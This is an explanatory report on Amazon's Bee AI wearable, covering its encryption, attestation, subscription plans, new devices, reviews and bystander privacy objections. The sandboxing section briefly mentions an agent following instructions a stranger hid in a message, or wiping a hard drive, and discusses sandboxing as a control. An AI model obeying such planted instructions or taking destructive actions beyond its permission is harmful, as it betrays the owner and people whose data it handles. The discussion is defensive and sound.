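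Pioneer still worked only with iPhones when BGR described it in early 2026, a year after the founders had promised Android support within weeks. Amazon does not appear to have added that support during Bee's first year there, though it had far more engineers than the eight-person start-up. Supporting Android would have required more than rewriting the app, because Daily Insights takes its health data from an Apple system that Android phones do not have.

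During Bee's first year inside Amazon, the device was sold for only one type of phone, and shipping apparently remained limited to the United States. Bee therefore lacked the worldwide reach that Zollo had given as a reason for joining Amazon.

Amazon eased early complaints about muting, since Pioneer no longer captured speech by default. If the owner forgets to switch off recording, it stops automatically after 15 minutes of silence. BGR questioned how well this works when people nearby keep talking. A busy café, for example, may never be quiet for that long. Amazon also introduced encryption that it says prevents its employees from reading customers' transcripts.

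Nobody outside Amazon knows how many people used Bee during this period. At CES, Amazon said customers used Alexa+ two to three times as much as the older Alexa, but it gave no sales or usage figures for Bee. At Sutin's early 2025 rate, Bee would sell about 36,500 devices in a year, while Eadicicco reported that Meta was selling millions of its AI glasses. Amazon's marketing may have raised Bee's sales well above that rate, or the limits on supported phones and countries may have held them back.

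Amazon's executives gave Bee a large role in their plans despite its small size. Rausch told Bloomberg that generative AI and the launch of Alexa+ had made it a good time to try wearables again, and that Amazon had preferred Zollo's team to starting from scratch. Panos Panay, the head of Amazon's devices business, told Eadicicco that most people would want an assistant that knew about their whole day, not only the part they spent at home. The more it knew, he argued, the better it could complete tasks for them. Panay was applying to Alexa the same reasoning that had led Bee from Pioneer's notes to Actions and Daily Insights. At CES, however, Amazon would not tell GeekWire whether it planned to connect Bee and Alexa.

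Zollo spoke more freely about hardware. She expected people to wear a "constellation of devices", with Bee available on several accessories to suit different tastes, and she thought there would eventually be room for devices with cameras. Rausch hinted at a makeover, which led Bloomberg to suggest that Bee might not remain a separate brand. But Amazon kept the name when it announced Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse that October. Neither the wristband nor the phone attachment replaced the other, in line with Zollo's prediction of several accessories.

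## How Bee processes speech and protects the data

The more Bee's records reveal about its owner, the more harm they could do in the wrong hands. Steve Korshakov, one of Bee's first engineers, said in a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair conference that a typical wearer captures about ten million tokens a year (*Privacy-Preserving Intelligence for an Always-On Personal Agent*, 2026). That is roughly 27,000 a day, or a little over two hours of talk. People usually say something extremely sensitive within the first week.

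Amazon relies mainly on encryption to protect the data. An encryption key is a long secret number used to scramble and unscramble text, so anyone who has the key can read the record. Many cloud services encrypt their customers' data but keep the keys, so their staff could read it. On its website, Bee promises encryption "that only you control" and says that not even Amazon can see the data unless the owner shares it. How far that is true depends on where the data and the key are at each stage.

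### The path of one sentence

If the wearer presses the button and tells a colleague, "I'll send you the contract by Friday," the microphones turn the sentence into digital audio, which at first exists only on the device. Bee does not say whether the device encrypts this audio or how much it can store when the phone is out of range.

The audio then has to travel through the phone to Bee's servers, a step Bee also doesn't describe. Data sent between a phone and a server is usually encrypted with a temporary key that the two agree on for that connection. Speech is almost certainly turned into text on the servers. In the guide to its command-line tool, a program for accessing Bee data from a computer, Bee says it makes transcripts inside "secure compute units".

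On the server, a speech model turns the audio into text and labels the speakers. The model can only transcribe audio it can decode, so the sound and the text both exist there in readable form for a time. Bee and Amazon say the software then deletes the audio. The text appears in a live transcript during the conversation.

When the conversation ends, or when the wearer presses the button twice, a language model writes the summary. The computer running the model receives the text but not the key to the owner's stored records. The promise about the contract may now appear in the transcript, the summary, a to-do item and the summary of the day. Bee can also attach the coordinates of where the two were talking.

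Bee encrypts these records and stores them in the cloud. The only permanent copy of the key is on the owner's phone, while Bee's servers hold a temporary copy in memory for up to seven days. Since October 2026, the storage period has depended on the plan. Bee lists 14 days for the free Bee Basic and unlimited storage for the paid Bee Pro on its help page, but does not say whether it erases a Basic customer's records after 14 days or only hides them. Basic customers cannot see transcripts, so they have nothing to check a summary against. The software presumably has to make a transcript to write the summary, but Bee does not explain what happens to it.

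Korshakov did not explain what happens to the record if an owner loses the phone that holds the only permanent key. A backup of the key would solve that problem, but it would also be another copy to protect. Bee now has a desktop app and has not described how the app gets readable text.

Bee does not state how long backups or search indexes survive after an owner deletes data. It could make a customer's whole archive unreadable at once by destroying every copy of the encryption key, but it does not claim to do so. Bee warns that deleting a conversation does not remove copies the owner has exported to a computer with the command-line tool. Amazon's history is a reason to want more detail about deletion, since BGR reports that American authorities fined the company $25 million in 2023 for keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely.

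### Whether Bee keeps audio

The most likely explanation for Siegler's remark that Bee can also make recordings is that Bee and Amazon use the word "recording" loosely. On a help page for Pioneer, Bee describes a short press of the button as "Start/stop recording". In the October 2026 launch announcement, Amazon (2026) states that audio is never stored, but in the same sentence describes a prompt that appears "each time a recording is started". In both places, recording means capturing speech to turn it into text. Siegler may have picked up this usage from the app or the help pages.

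Bee's tools for programmers support this explanation. With the command-line tool, an owner can retrieve transcripts, summaries, facts, to-dos, visited places and photos, as well as voice notes in text form. The tool has a command for downloading a photo but none for downloading audio. This is not proof, because Bee's *API*, a guide to connecting other software to Bee, lists only some of the available data. But owners have complained about messy transcripts since 2025, and letting them replay the conversation would be an obvious remedy if Bee had the audio.

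Owners can be fairly confident that Bee keeps no archive of recordings, but it is less clear whether it stores audio briefly. In early 2025, Sutin described a larger model that processed speech again after the live transcription. A sample transcript in the command-line guide is labelled "realtime: false", which suggests that the saved version still comes from a later pass. Bee has not explained whether that pass uses the audio or only corrects the text. If it uses the audio, Bee has to keep it until the pass finishes, perhaps for the length of a conversation. Otherwise, Bee can delete the audio immediately.

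### A key that the server only borrows

Messaging apps such as Signal use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the users' own devices, not the company's servers, decrypt messages. Bee cannot simply copy this, because its servers need a decrypted conversation to summarise it. The password-manager company 1Password describes the same difficulty with features that need a server to process customers' data. Bee could in principle do everything on the phone, but Korshakov wants its agent to work for days at a time without draining the phone's battery or needing the phone to be online.

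Both companies adopted confidential computing. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that special hardware isolates a running program and encrypts its memory, decrypting data only when a computation needs it. The data should stay secret even if someone takes over the server's operating system.

This protects the data from people outside the program, but a malicious program could still send every transcript to its maker. The phone therefore requires attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software the server is running, before it hands over the key. In a typical system, the server's hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, a number that changes if even one character of the code changes, and signs it with its own secret key. The phone checks both the signature and the fingerprint. Korshakov said Bee's version was too complicated for the talk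 and promised to publish the details at some point.

The phone checks the fingerprint against a public log of software releases kept by Sigstore, an open-source project. Anyone can read the log, and its structure makes it very hard to remove or alter an entry unnoticed. The phone releases the key only if the server's software appears there. If Bee built a special version to spy on one customer, it would have to put that version in the log, where anyone could see it, or the customer's phone would not release the key.

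After these checks, the phone shares the key with Bee's main server, which copies it to selected other servers in the protected environment. These servers delete the key after seven days. Korshakov chose that limit as a realistic period for an agent to do something useful without contact from its owner. With a 24-hour limit, a task could fail because the owner had not opened their phone that day.

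If a customer uses the app regularly, the servers presumably get a fresh copy of the key long before the old one expires, so Bee's cloud would hold a working key almost all the time. The phrase "only you control" is fair if it means that no employee can use the key, but it is misleading if a customer takes it to mean that the key never leaves the phone. The security of the data depends on the protected environment keeping its copy of the key secret.

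Each server also has a certificate, a digital document that proves its identity at the start of a secure connection. An ordinary certificate shows only that the phone has reached the right company. Bee adds the attestation documents and the proofs from the log to the certificate, so the phone can check the server's identity and its software together. Bee issues these certificates itself because, according to Korshakov, certificates from a public authority would fill up the public logs that track them. Other programs therefore do not trust Bee's servers until someone installs Bee's own certificate. Bee's API guide shows how to connect this way using curl, a standard tool. Curl checks who signed the certificate but not Bee's attestation proofs, so a programmer who copies the example gets weaker protection than the phone app provides.

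Readable text must not leave the protected environment, so Bee runs its language models on its own servers and does not send conversations to an outside AI company. Bee's September 2025 privacy notice still allowed it to do so. Bee now advertises "top AI models" to Pro subscribers without naming them. If Korshakov's account is correct, those models must also run inside Bee's environment.

Amazon calls Bee's protected cloud environment Bee Private Compute. Korshakov spoke instead of "our confidential compute", and the command-line guide uses the phrase "secure compute units". Each term refers to a place in the cloud where software can read customers' data but Amazon's staff cannot, so Korshakov's talk probably describes how Bee Private Compute works. However, he gave the talk before the October 2026 launch, and Amazon may have changed parts of the system since.

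### Protection from Amazon itself

Before the sale, Bee was an ordinary customer of Amazon's cloud, and Amazon guaranteed that it could not see Bee's data. Korshakov said that once Bee was part of Amazon, it also had to protect its users from people inside the company.

Bee responded by dividing the authority to release software. A separate group at Amazon, possibly more than one, controls the transparency log and the keys that sign new releases. Bee's engineers built the matching keys into the phone app and the servers, so they cannot approve their own changes. Getting the required sign-off from senior employees is slow, so Bee splits each release into two parts. It first gets approval for a base image, which every server starts from and which includes the tools that measure what else is on the machine. For each later deployment, it adds a manifest, a list of exactly what will run, to the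 log.

Korshakov said this made an unauthorised change "virtually impossible" at a company of Amazon's size. It is a strong obstacle to one engineer or one team, but a weaker one to Amazon's leadership, which employs both groups and could tell them to cooperate.

Customers may also have to trust Amazon for attestation. Bee runs on ordinary rented servers in Amazon's cloud, where attestation can come from Amazon's own Nitro hardware or from AMD processors. Korshakov did not specify which Bee uses. If it uses Nitro, a customer's phone relies on a signature from an Amazon product to check Amazon's servers.

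The phone app, which Amazon writes, matters even more because it holds the permanent key and performs the checks. Korshakov described log entries for the server software but not for the app. An app update that skipped the checks or copied the key elsewhere would defeat the design even if the servers didn't change. Researchers might find such an update by reverse-engineering the app, but it would not show up in the log he described.

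Korshakov tried to limit how much users have to take on trust. Bee wrote only about 20,000 lines of code for the system, most of it to check attestation, and otherwise relied on widely used software. He had previously worked at the messaging company Telegram, which built its own cryptography, an approach he called "questionable".

### Keeping the agent in a sandbox

Encryption keeps people out of the data, but it does not stop Bee's own agent from misusing access that the owner has given it. The agent might misread a conversation and send the wrong email, or follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a message. An audience member asked Korshakov what would stop an agent from wiping a hard drive. He replied that his team had tried several ways of controlling agents and that only sandboxing worked. A sandbox is a closed environment in which software can reach only the files and services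 that the sandbox's makers have put there. Korshakov compared this restriction to the brain's inability to stop the heart at will.

He wants the agent to be as free as possible inside the sandbox, but to go through an intermediary to change anything outside it. He did not describe that intermediary or say whether the owner has to approve each action. This is the harder part of the problem for Bee, because the product is partly designed to send emails and create appointments. A sandbox can keep the agent away from a customer's hard drive, but it can't prevent an agent that is allowed to send email from sending a bad one.

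### Which attackers the design stops

The table applies the design, assuming that it works as Korshakov described, to the people who might want a customer's conversations.

| Who wants the data | What stands in the way | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A curious Amazon employee | Encrypted storage and encrypted server memory | Stopped |
| A thief with a copy of the database | The database does not contain the key | Stopped |
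| A Bee engineer who secretly changes the server software | Another team's approval, and phones that reject software missing from the log | Stopped, or visible in the log |
| A hacker who finds a flaw in approved server software | A small amount of custom code, and audits | Possible |
| Amazon's leadership | The public log, and outside scrutiny of the app | Possible, but hard to hide on the servers |
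| Someone with the owner's unlocked phone | Nothing in this design | Not stopped |
| An app or AI assistant that the owner has connected | The limits of the permission the owner gave | Not stopped |
| The owner | Nothing | Not stopped |

Attestation shows that a server is running a particular program but doesn't show that the program is safe. An approved release can still contain mistakes, and Korshakov acknowledged that Bee's software has bugs.

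For many owners, a partner or relative who knows the phone's passcode is a more realistic threat than an Amazon engineer. That person can read everything in the app. They could also switch on Developer Mode by tapping the version number in the settings five times, and probably use it to connect their own computer. After that, they might not need the phone again. According to the API guide, a program can request a customer's conversations with a token, which works like a password. The sample request includes no encryption key, so the server apparently decrypts the records with its temporary copy of the key. Anyone who steals the token could read them from elsewhere.

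The command-line tool can also open a local connection to Bee data that requires no password. Bee warns programmers not to expose this connection to the internet. Even if they don't, other software on the same computer, including malware, may be able to use it.

Linking Bee to other assistants weakens its data protection more than Bee's wording implies. Owners can link Bee to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, or to OpenAI's Codex, and Bee describes this as happening "with your data staying on your machine". The link runs on the owner's computer, but those assistants normally send text to their makers' servers to produce an answer. Any conversation they look up therefore goes there too, under the other company's privacy rules. In principle, the same happens when an owner links Bee to Alexa+ or to Amazon's shop, but the data then goes to Amazon. Bee's promise allows this because the owner has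 chosen to share the data.

All of these measures protect the owner's control over the record but do nothing for the other people in the conversation. Bee's indicator light and consent prompt do not reach them, as a former Amazon security engineer argued in GeekWire's *Amazon’s new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (2026).

### What an outsider can check

Korshakov said anyone can look up Bee's software in the Sigstore log. A researcher can also connect to Bee's servers and examine their certificates. Someone with enough skill could use these two checks to find out whether Bee is running software that it has logged.

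A fingerprint identifies a program without revealing what it does. To confirm that Bee deletes audio, or that no hidden function copies transcripts, someone would have to examine the program itself. Bee keeps a copy of everything it has deployed and can give auditors any version, but it does not release these copies to the public. Bee had also not published its attestation method when Korshakov spoke.

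Korshakov said that auditors have examined the system and that Bee works "all the time" with high-profile audit companies and reviewers inside Amazon. He did not name the companies or describe their findings, and Bee has not made the full audits public. Bee designed the system so that outsiders could check it, but customers have only Bee's word for the results. This is still better than an ordinary privacy promise, because Bee would have to deceive the auditors to lie about its server software, and doing so would leave evidence in a log that Amazon cannot easily rewrite.

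### The privacy notice and legal demands

Bee had its own privacy notice in September 2025. By November 2026, Bee's website showed Amazon's company-wide *Privacy Notice* (2026) instead, last updated on 30 June. This notice gives Amazon much more freedom to use data than Bee's advertising suggests. It allows Amazon to use personal information to develop generative AI, recommend products and choose advertisements, and to share it with outside companies that work on Amazon's behalf. The notice does not repeat Bee's July 2025 promise not to train AI models on users' data.

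For transcripts and summaries, the encryption should prevent most of these uses, since Amazon cannot train a model on text it cannot read. But the encryption is a technical barrier that Amazon itself maintains, with few legal limits behind it. If Amazon weakened it, or the customer shared the data, the general notice would permit many uses of the data.

Amazon promises never to make its policies materially less protective of information it has already collected unless the affected customers consent. It also accepts that customer information it acquires when it buys a business remains subject to the promises in the earlier privacy notice. People who used Pioneer before the sale can therefore argue that Bee's old promises still cover their conversations from that time. No such older notice applies to people who bought a Bee in October 2026.

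The notice also covers information that Bee's encryption may not protect. Amazon collects names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses, and device locations and times of use. Korshakov said that Bee encrypts "everything", but he was talking about what the device captures. An account needs a readable name and a means of payment, and a server needs an internet address to reply to. Neither he nor Amazon has said which of a Bee customer's other details stay readable.

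Amazon can hand over any data it can read. The notice allows it to release personal information when it believes this is appropriate to comply with the law or to protect someone's rights, property or safety. This leaves some of the judgement to Amazon, which gave police Ring footage without a warrant in 2022. Releasing Bee data could reveal who owns a device and perhaps when and where they used it.

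The conversations are harder to reach. Amazon could give investigators the stored records, but these would be useless without the key. Investigators could also seek the temporary copy in server memory, but under Korshakov's design Amazon cannot extract it with the software now running. A court would have to order Amazon to write new software, and phones would accept it only after Amazon signed it and added it to the public log. It is unclear whether an American court can demand this. The FBI sought a similar order against Apple in 2016, to get into an attacker's iPhone, but dropped the case before the courts settled the question.

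Investigators can get the data more easily from the owner. Police with a warrant can search a phone and, if they can unlock it, read whatever the app shows. In a civil case such as a divorce or a dispute with an employer, a court can order someone to produce relevant documents, including transcripts they can obtain from Bee's servers. Deleting a transcript may not help the owner, because courts can penalise people who destroy evidence once they expect a lawsuit. Without Bee, the other side would have had only the participants' memories of what they said.

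## The October 2026 launch: Bee Frontier, Bee Eclipse and Bee Pro

For its first year inside Amazon, Bee sold only the device it had designed as a start-up. On 15 October 2026 Amazon announced a new wristband, Bee Frontier, and a phone attachment, Bee Eclipse. It also introduced a desktop app, connections to Alexa+ and Amazon's shop, and a subscription called Bee Pro. *Amazon's New Gadgets Include An AI Assistant That's Always Listening To You* (Shukla, 2026) reports that Amazon also brought out tablets, Kindles, Ring cameras and a Fire TV stick in the same few weeks.

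The subscription will probably affect buyers more than the new hardware will. Frontier is a modest update of Pioneer, but Amazon now charges a monthly fee for much of the software that Pioneer owners got with the device.

### The three devices compared

A dash in the table marks a detail that Amazon left out of its launch descriptions.

| | Bee Pioneer | Bee Frontier | Bee Eclipse |
|---|---|---|---|
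| Form | Wristband or clip | Wristband or clip | Card-sized, attaches magnetically to the back of a phone |
| Price | $49.99 | $74.99 | $99.99 |
| Advertised battery life | 7 days | Up to 7 days | More than 21 days |
| Water resistance | – | IP67 | – |
| Microphones | Two | Two, with noise filtering | – |
| Controls | One button | One button | One button |
| Colours | – | Lavender, Sage, Onyx | Midnight, Blush, Honey, Silver |
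| Phones | iPhone; Android unclear | iPhone and, it appears, Android | Phones with MagSafe or Qi2 magnets |
| Availability | United States, from 2025 | United States, from 15 October 2026 | Announced without a sale date |

Frontier costs 50% more than Pioneer and looks much like it. Like Pioneer, it charges over USB-C and has no display or health sensors. The clearest improvement is the water rating, IP67, which means that dust cannot get in and the device should survive half an hour under a metre of fresh water, so the owner can wear it in the rain or while washing up.

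Amazon says the noise filtering lets Frontier pick out what matters in a crowded restaurant or an open office. Pioneer had mixed up Song, her friend and their waiter at a restaurant dinner. A filter can remove the clatter of plates, which should help the speech software get more words right. It is less likely to help with the waiter, because his voice is also speech. To leave him out, the software has to work out who is part of the conversation.

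Owners can also choose how long a silence must last before Frontier switches off, and the options include five and 15 minutes. The owner has to press the button before the assistant starts listening, although Shukla's headline calls it "always listening".

Bee now appears to have an Android app, since the company tells customers on its help page to subscribe through either Apple's App Store or the Google Play Store. It is unclear whether the Android app also works with Pioneer.

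Amazon put Frontier on sale in its US shop on the day of the announcement. It listed Eclipse there as "coming soon" and offered to email customers when it became available, according to Tech Stories Online's *Bee Frontier AI Wearable and Bee Eclipse Phone Attachment Listed on Amazon* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amazon Sells Bee Frontier for $74.99, Plans Phone-Mounted Eclipse* (2026) confirms that Eclipse still had no release date four days later. No news report of Eclipse going on sale seems to have appeared by early December, so it was probably still unavailable then. There is also no sign that Amazon was selling either device outside the United States.

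### What Eclipse adds for phone calls

Eclipse is about the size of a credit card and attaches magnetically to the back of a phone. *Amazon launches two Bee AI recorders to remember everything you say* (Romero, 2026) specifies phones with MagSafe, Apple's magnetic attachment system, or Qi2, a wireless charging standard that uses a similar ring of magnets. Owners of other phones would presumably need a magnetic case.

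Eclipse's main advantage over the wristbands is that it can follow both sides of a phone call. When someone wearing a Frontier holds a phone to one ear, the microphones pick up only the wearer's side. If a sister on the other end proposes flying on Thursday and staying near the harbour, the wristband may pick up only "yes, that works" and "no, too expensive", and no language model can recover the plan from that. Amazon's example for Eclipse is a call with family or friends about a holiday, after which the summary lists the arrival times and restaurants they discussed.

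Eclipse sits on the phone but has its own microphone and battery, so it also avoids the interruptions that had put the founders off a phone app.

Amazon does not explain in its description how Eclipse picks up the other person's voice. If the phone is on speaker, any nearby microphone could record it. If the owner holds the phone to their ear, a device on the back of the phone has to pick up faint sound from the earpiece or vibrations in the phone's body. Earphones would be harder still, because the other person's voice goes straight into the owner's ear. Bee advertises "both sides of every call" on its website, and reviewers will need to test that claim, particularly with earphones.

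Each time the owner starts Eclipse on a call, a prompt reminds them to ask the other participants for permission.

Eclipse also captures conversations in person, and Rao attributes its longer battery life to its larger size. Its microphone is well placed when the phone is on a meeting table, but not when the phone is in a pocket or handbag, where many people keep it while talking to friends. Frontier stays on the wrist or collar and should hear those conversations better. Eclipse therefore suits someone who spends the day on calls and in meetings, while Frontier suits someone who wants notes on everything else. People who charge their phones wirelessly will presumably have to take Eclipse off and put it back each time, although Amazon promises "nothing extra to remember".

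### The desktop app and the connected services

Until the launch, most owners read their summaries on a phone. The new desktop app shows them on a computer, which makes it easier to copy a meeting's decisions into a document. The phone and desktop apps can both arrange a summary with a template, and Amazon mentions templates for lectures, care plans and brainstorms.

Bee can also draw on other services if the owner connects them. Gmail and Microsoft Outlook let it find important messages and, through the Actions feature, draft replies after a meeting. Google Calendar lets it create invitations and work out what a conversation was about. Apple's HealthKit supplies health data, and photos illustrate the record of the day.

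Outlook may be the most useful of these for people who bought Bee for work, since many employers use Microsoft's email. But those employers often control which outside programs can connect to a work account, and some will not want one that also listens to meetings.

Bee's agent can do more with each connection, but it can also make more mistakes. Amazon paid the security firm Trail of Bits to assess Bee Private Compute, the protected cloud environment, and the firm found 21 problems. EconoTimes reports that by 9 September 2026 the firm considered 17 of them resolved, two partly resolved and two unresolved. Trail of Bits also recommended separate audits of the agent's sandbox and of the integrations once Bee had switched them on for ordinary users. The 17 fixes are reassuring about the core system, but they do not cover what the firm wanted audited later.

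With the link to Alexa+, Amazon has answered a question it declined to answer in January. If a friend recommends a book over lunch, the owner can ask Alexa for the title that evening through an Echo speaker, without picking up the phone. This is a demanding example because the title may come up only once, and the software has to recognize it correctly. Alexa can only read out the text that Bee has saved, and Pioneer's summaries had captured the general subject of a meeting better than names.

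Bee's link to Amazon.com turns conversations into shopping suggestions. Someone who tells a partner they need dish soap may later see it recommended on Amazon's home page and in the Bee apps. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon's new AI devices can listen to conversations and suggest things* that this works only for Bee Pro subscribers who have opted in. Amazon describes these as recommendations, so the owner still decides whether to buy.

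### Bee Basic and Bee Pro

Every new customer gets Bee Pro free for 30 days. After that, the customer either pays or drops to Bee Basic. Bee sets out the difference on its help page:

| Feature | Bee Basic | Bee Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing conversations | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of conversations | Yes | Yes |
| Storage | 14 days | Unlimited |
| Transcripts | No | Yes |
| Daily summaries | No | Yes |
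| Suggested to-dos | No | Yes |
| Templates | No | Yes |
| Grow (personal insights and patterns) | No | Yes |
| Desktop app | No | Yes |
| Gmail, Outlook and calendar | No | Yes |
| Photos and health data | No | Yes |
| Alexa+ | No | Yes |
| Amazon shopping | No | Yes |

Press accounts differ from Bee's page in places. Rao writes that all customers get "recaps" along with 14 days of memory, which could lead a reader to expect the daily summary that Bee reserves for subscribers. Rao also mentions transcripts in the apps without adding that Basic customers cannot see them, and lists a chat assistant as a Pro benefit, though Bee's comparison does not include one. EconoTimes gives the annual price as $99.99, while Bee gives $99. Bee's page is the better guide because Bee sets the terms, though it can change them.

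Basic does much less than the product reviewers tested in 2025. If a wearer promises a colleague a contract by Friday, the promise may appear in a summary of that conversation, but Bee does not put it on a to-do list, draft the email or remind the wearer in the evening. The wearer has to open the app and read the summary to be reminded, and can no longer view it after two weeks.

The lack of transcripts is more serious than it looks in the table, because it leaves Basic customers, who pay nothing, with the fewest ways to notice when Bee is wrong. Shukla also reports that subscribers get better models for processing audio. If so, Basic summaries may also contain more mistakes, though Bee has not published a comparison.

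When the free month ends, a new owner may have 30 days of conversations, but Basic's limit covers only the latest 14 days. Bee may delete the rest, so it is safest to copy anything important before the month ends.

### What earlier Pioneer owners keep

People who bought a Pioneer before 15 October 2026 keep their existing features for free. These include transcripts, daily summaries and suggested tasks, so Pioneer owners get much of what Frontier buyers have to subscribe to. Newer features such as the desktop app are part of Bee Pro, and the Alexa+ and shopping links presumably are too.

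Someone who paid $49.99 for a Pioneer in September gets more software features without a subscription than someone who paid $74.99 for a Frontier in November. For Pioneer owners, the Frontier's water rating and noise filtering are weak reasons to upgrade. It is also unclear whether they would keep their free features if they upgraded or had to replace a broken Pioneer, because Bee ties the offer to the purchase of a Pioneer and does not mention replacements.

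Bee gives no end date for the arrangement. Honouring it should not cost Amazon much, since Bee's known sales before the purchase were small and the price of running language models had been falling. It also avoids a dispute with Amazon's most committed customers, who bought a device with no subscription and would have had good reason to object to one.

### The cost over two years

Bee Pro costs $11.99 a month or $99 a year. For a Frontier owner who pays monthly, two years consist of one free month and 23 paid ones:

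$74.99 + (23 × $11.99) = $350.76

With two annual plans, the total is:

$74.99 + (2 × $99) = $272.99

The annual plans save $77.77 over paying monthly and, if they start after the free month, last about a month longer. For Eclipse, the total is $375.76 with monthly payments and $297.99 with annual plans. All figures are before tax. An owner who stays on Basic pays only for the device.

After seven monthly payments, a subscriber has spent more on the service than on the Frontier itself. Over two years at the monthly rate, the subscription makes up almost four fifths of the total cost, so comparing Bee with rival devices by purchase price alone leaves out most of what a buyer will pay. The annual plan costs a little more than eight monthly payments, so it saves money only for people who use the device for at least nine months.

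Bee says that subscriptions help pay for the AI services behind the paid features, EconoTimes reports. Bee has to pay to transcribe and summarise conversations for as long as an owner uses the device, but it receives the purchase price only once. The subscription that the founders had planned launched 15 months after Zollo announced the sale to Amazon. It cost well under the $19 a month that news reports had mentioned.

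### Siegler's test of Frontier

As of early December 2026, the only first-hand test of the new devices appears to be by M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass. He bought a Frontier "almost on a whim" and wrote about it on 25 October, ten days after it went on sale. Nobody seems to have reviewed Eclipse, perhaps because it was not available to buy.

During set-up, Siegler taught the app to recognise only his own voice, but it soon identified his family members, their names, and what they wanted and needed. He found this both remarkable and creepy. He thought the summaries and suggested actions were very good, "maybe not 100% accurate" but close enough to help him remember things.

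Frontier's identification of Siegler's family is a real advance on some earlier tests. In May 2026, TechCrunch's reviewer still had to correct speakers' names in Pioneer's transcripts. Bee has not explained how Frontier identified the family, but the software could separate the voices and then pick up names from the way people address each other. This method suits a family, because the same few people talk every day, often in a quiet room, and use each other's names. At a networking event, many strangers may each give their name only once, over the noise of a crowd. Siegler did not report testing Frontier at such an event, and little can be inferred from its success at home about how well it would do there.

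Siegler's other example was the disputed hotel bill, where Bee's summary supported his memory that he had not ordered the drink. This shows why someone might want the device, but it is limited evidence of accuracy because summaries leave things out. If the summary does not mention a second drink, perhaps nobody ordered one, or perhaps the language model dropped the order as a minor detail. A summary that stated exactly what he had ordered would be stronger evidence, and the transcript would be better still. Siegler does not quote either, or say whether the hotel removed the charge. He also acknowledges that somebody could probably manipulate such a record.

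He was almost certainly using the paid service during his test, because a Frontier bought after 15 October came with 30 days of Bee Pro. Basic does not include the suggested actions he praised. If he had not subscribed and the wrong charge had appeared on a credit card statement a month later, the summary would have passed the 14-day limit and he would have had no transcript to check.

Siegler's enthusiastic account is credible evidence that Frontier can be useful and often gets things right, because he paid for the device, had followed AI wearables for years, and had criticised several of them. But he did not count its errors, and a user's general impression tends to miss some kinds of error. The failure that matters most in a memory aid is leaving out a promise that the user has also forgotten, and people are much less likely to notice that than a summary that contradicts what they remember.

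Even a careful count by one person would leave a lot of doubt. If Bee gets one summary in ten wrong, the chance that Siegler would find no mistakes in 20 summaries is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. A perfect score would therefore not rule out an error rate that would trouble anyone who relied on Bee at work. The 20 summaries would also come from one household and one set of accents.

The customer reviews on Bee's website come from more people, but they can only be about Pioneer and the earlier software, because the latest is dated 13 October, two days before Frontier went on sale. Bee displays a rating of 4.8 from the App Store and quotes eight satisfied customers. One is hard of hearing and calls the device one of the most helpful tools in their daily life, and another has ADHD and says it has made them less forgetful. These accounts resemble the letters from people with memory problems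 that Sutin described in 2025. They suggest that Bee helps some people far more than it helps a journalist with a good memory, though the company chose which reviews to show.

A proper test would run Frontier alongside an ordinary recorder, with the consent of everyone present, and compare the results. Testers could count the words Frontier misheard, the sentences it attributed to the wrong speaker, the promises it missed and the ones it invented. They would need to repeat the test at home, in meetings, in restaurants and with the television on, and include people with different accents. Amazon could easily run such a test, but it has published no accuracy figures for either Bee device.

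## Objections: bystanders, recording law and shopping

A more accurate Bee would satisfy most of its reviewers, but not the people who object to having it in the room. Their complaints about the October 2026 launch concerned whose words the device captures and what Amazon might do with them.

On launch day, Slashdot's *Amazon Launches New Bee 'Personal AI' Devices That Listen to Conversations* (2026) carried the tag "could-it-bee-any-creepier" and described the devices as recording continuously, although Bee starts recording only when its owner presses a button. TechRadar's *Amazon's new Bee AI device*, an opinion piece from the following week, called the link between private conversation and Amazon's shop "deeply unsettling", but accepted that a device that remembers appointments and promises could save people a lot of time. Siegler thought the launch deserved more attention than it got.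 Nobody seems to have polled the public about Bee, so it is hard to tell how many people share these views.

### People who never chose the device

Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud computing business, told GeekWire that Bee's consent prompt and indicator light notify the wearer but not the people nearby. Williams is now chief information security officer at Sigma360. In response, Amazon cited its safeguards, including automatic shutoff and reminders to ask permission.

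The reminders help only if the wearer acts on them. Frontier has no display, so a prompt presumably appears on the phone, which may be in a pocket when the wearer presses the button. Amazon describes the prompt as a reminder to get permission from "call participants", so it is unclear what a Frontier owner sees before a conversation in person. A prompt at the start also doesn't remind the wearer to ask anyone who joins later. Asking is awkward, which is why Eadicicco often left her devices in a bag when she was with friends.

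Automatic shutoff is a weaker safeguard for bystanders because it depends on silence, and a bystander's own talking keeps Bee on. It mainly protects people who arrive after the room has been quiet for a while.

BGR pointed out that Pioneer's green light is not immediately visible, especially on the wrist, where a sleeve can cover it. Someone who does notice it still has to know what it means. Eclipse sits on the back of the phone, so its light probably faces the table when the phone lies screen up in a meeting. A person on the other end of a call cannot see a light.

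Bee's encryption does not solve this problem, and in one respect it makes the bystander's position worse. Suppose a colleague tells a Frontier owner that she is looking for another job. Bee encrypts the transcript with a key stored on the owner's phone. The colleague has neither the key nor an account, so she cannot see what Bee wrote or correct an error in the summary, such as a claim that she has already resigned. She could ask Amazon to delete the passage, but if the encryption works as Amazon describes, its staff cannot search the owner's records for her name.

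The colleague gets some benefit from it, since it keeps her words from Amazon's employees and from a thief who copies the database. But she probably has more to fear from people she knows, such as the owner or their shared manager. Her only remedy is to find out that the record exists, ask the owner to delete it and trust that the owner has done so. Amazon wrote its privacy notice for people who use its services, and the colleague was not using them when she had lunch. Amazon treats use of its services as consent, and offers users access and deletion where the law requires it.

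Sutin told Magid in 2025 that Bee takes in other people's speech as context, but that its summaries focus on what the wearer said. Magid liked the device but said his biggest concern was the people around the wearer, ahead of the wearer's own privacy. The context can be detailed. Siegler's Frontier, for example, picked up his family's names and wishes.

Klosowski (2026) writes in *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that privacy "has always been a team sport". A person who lets an app read their address book already gives away their friends' phone numbers. Klosowski argues that the new products drastically change the situation by involving strangers, colleagues, family and friends in one user's choices in the physical world.

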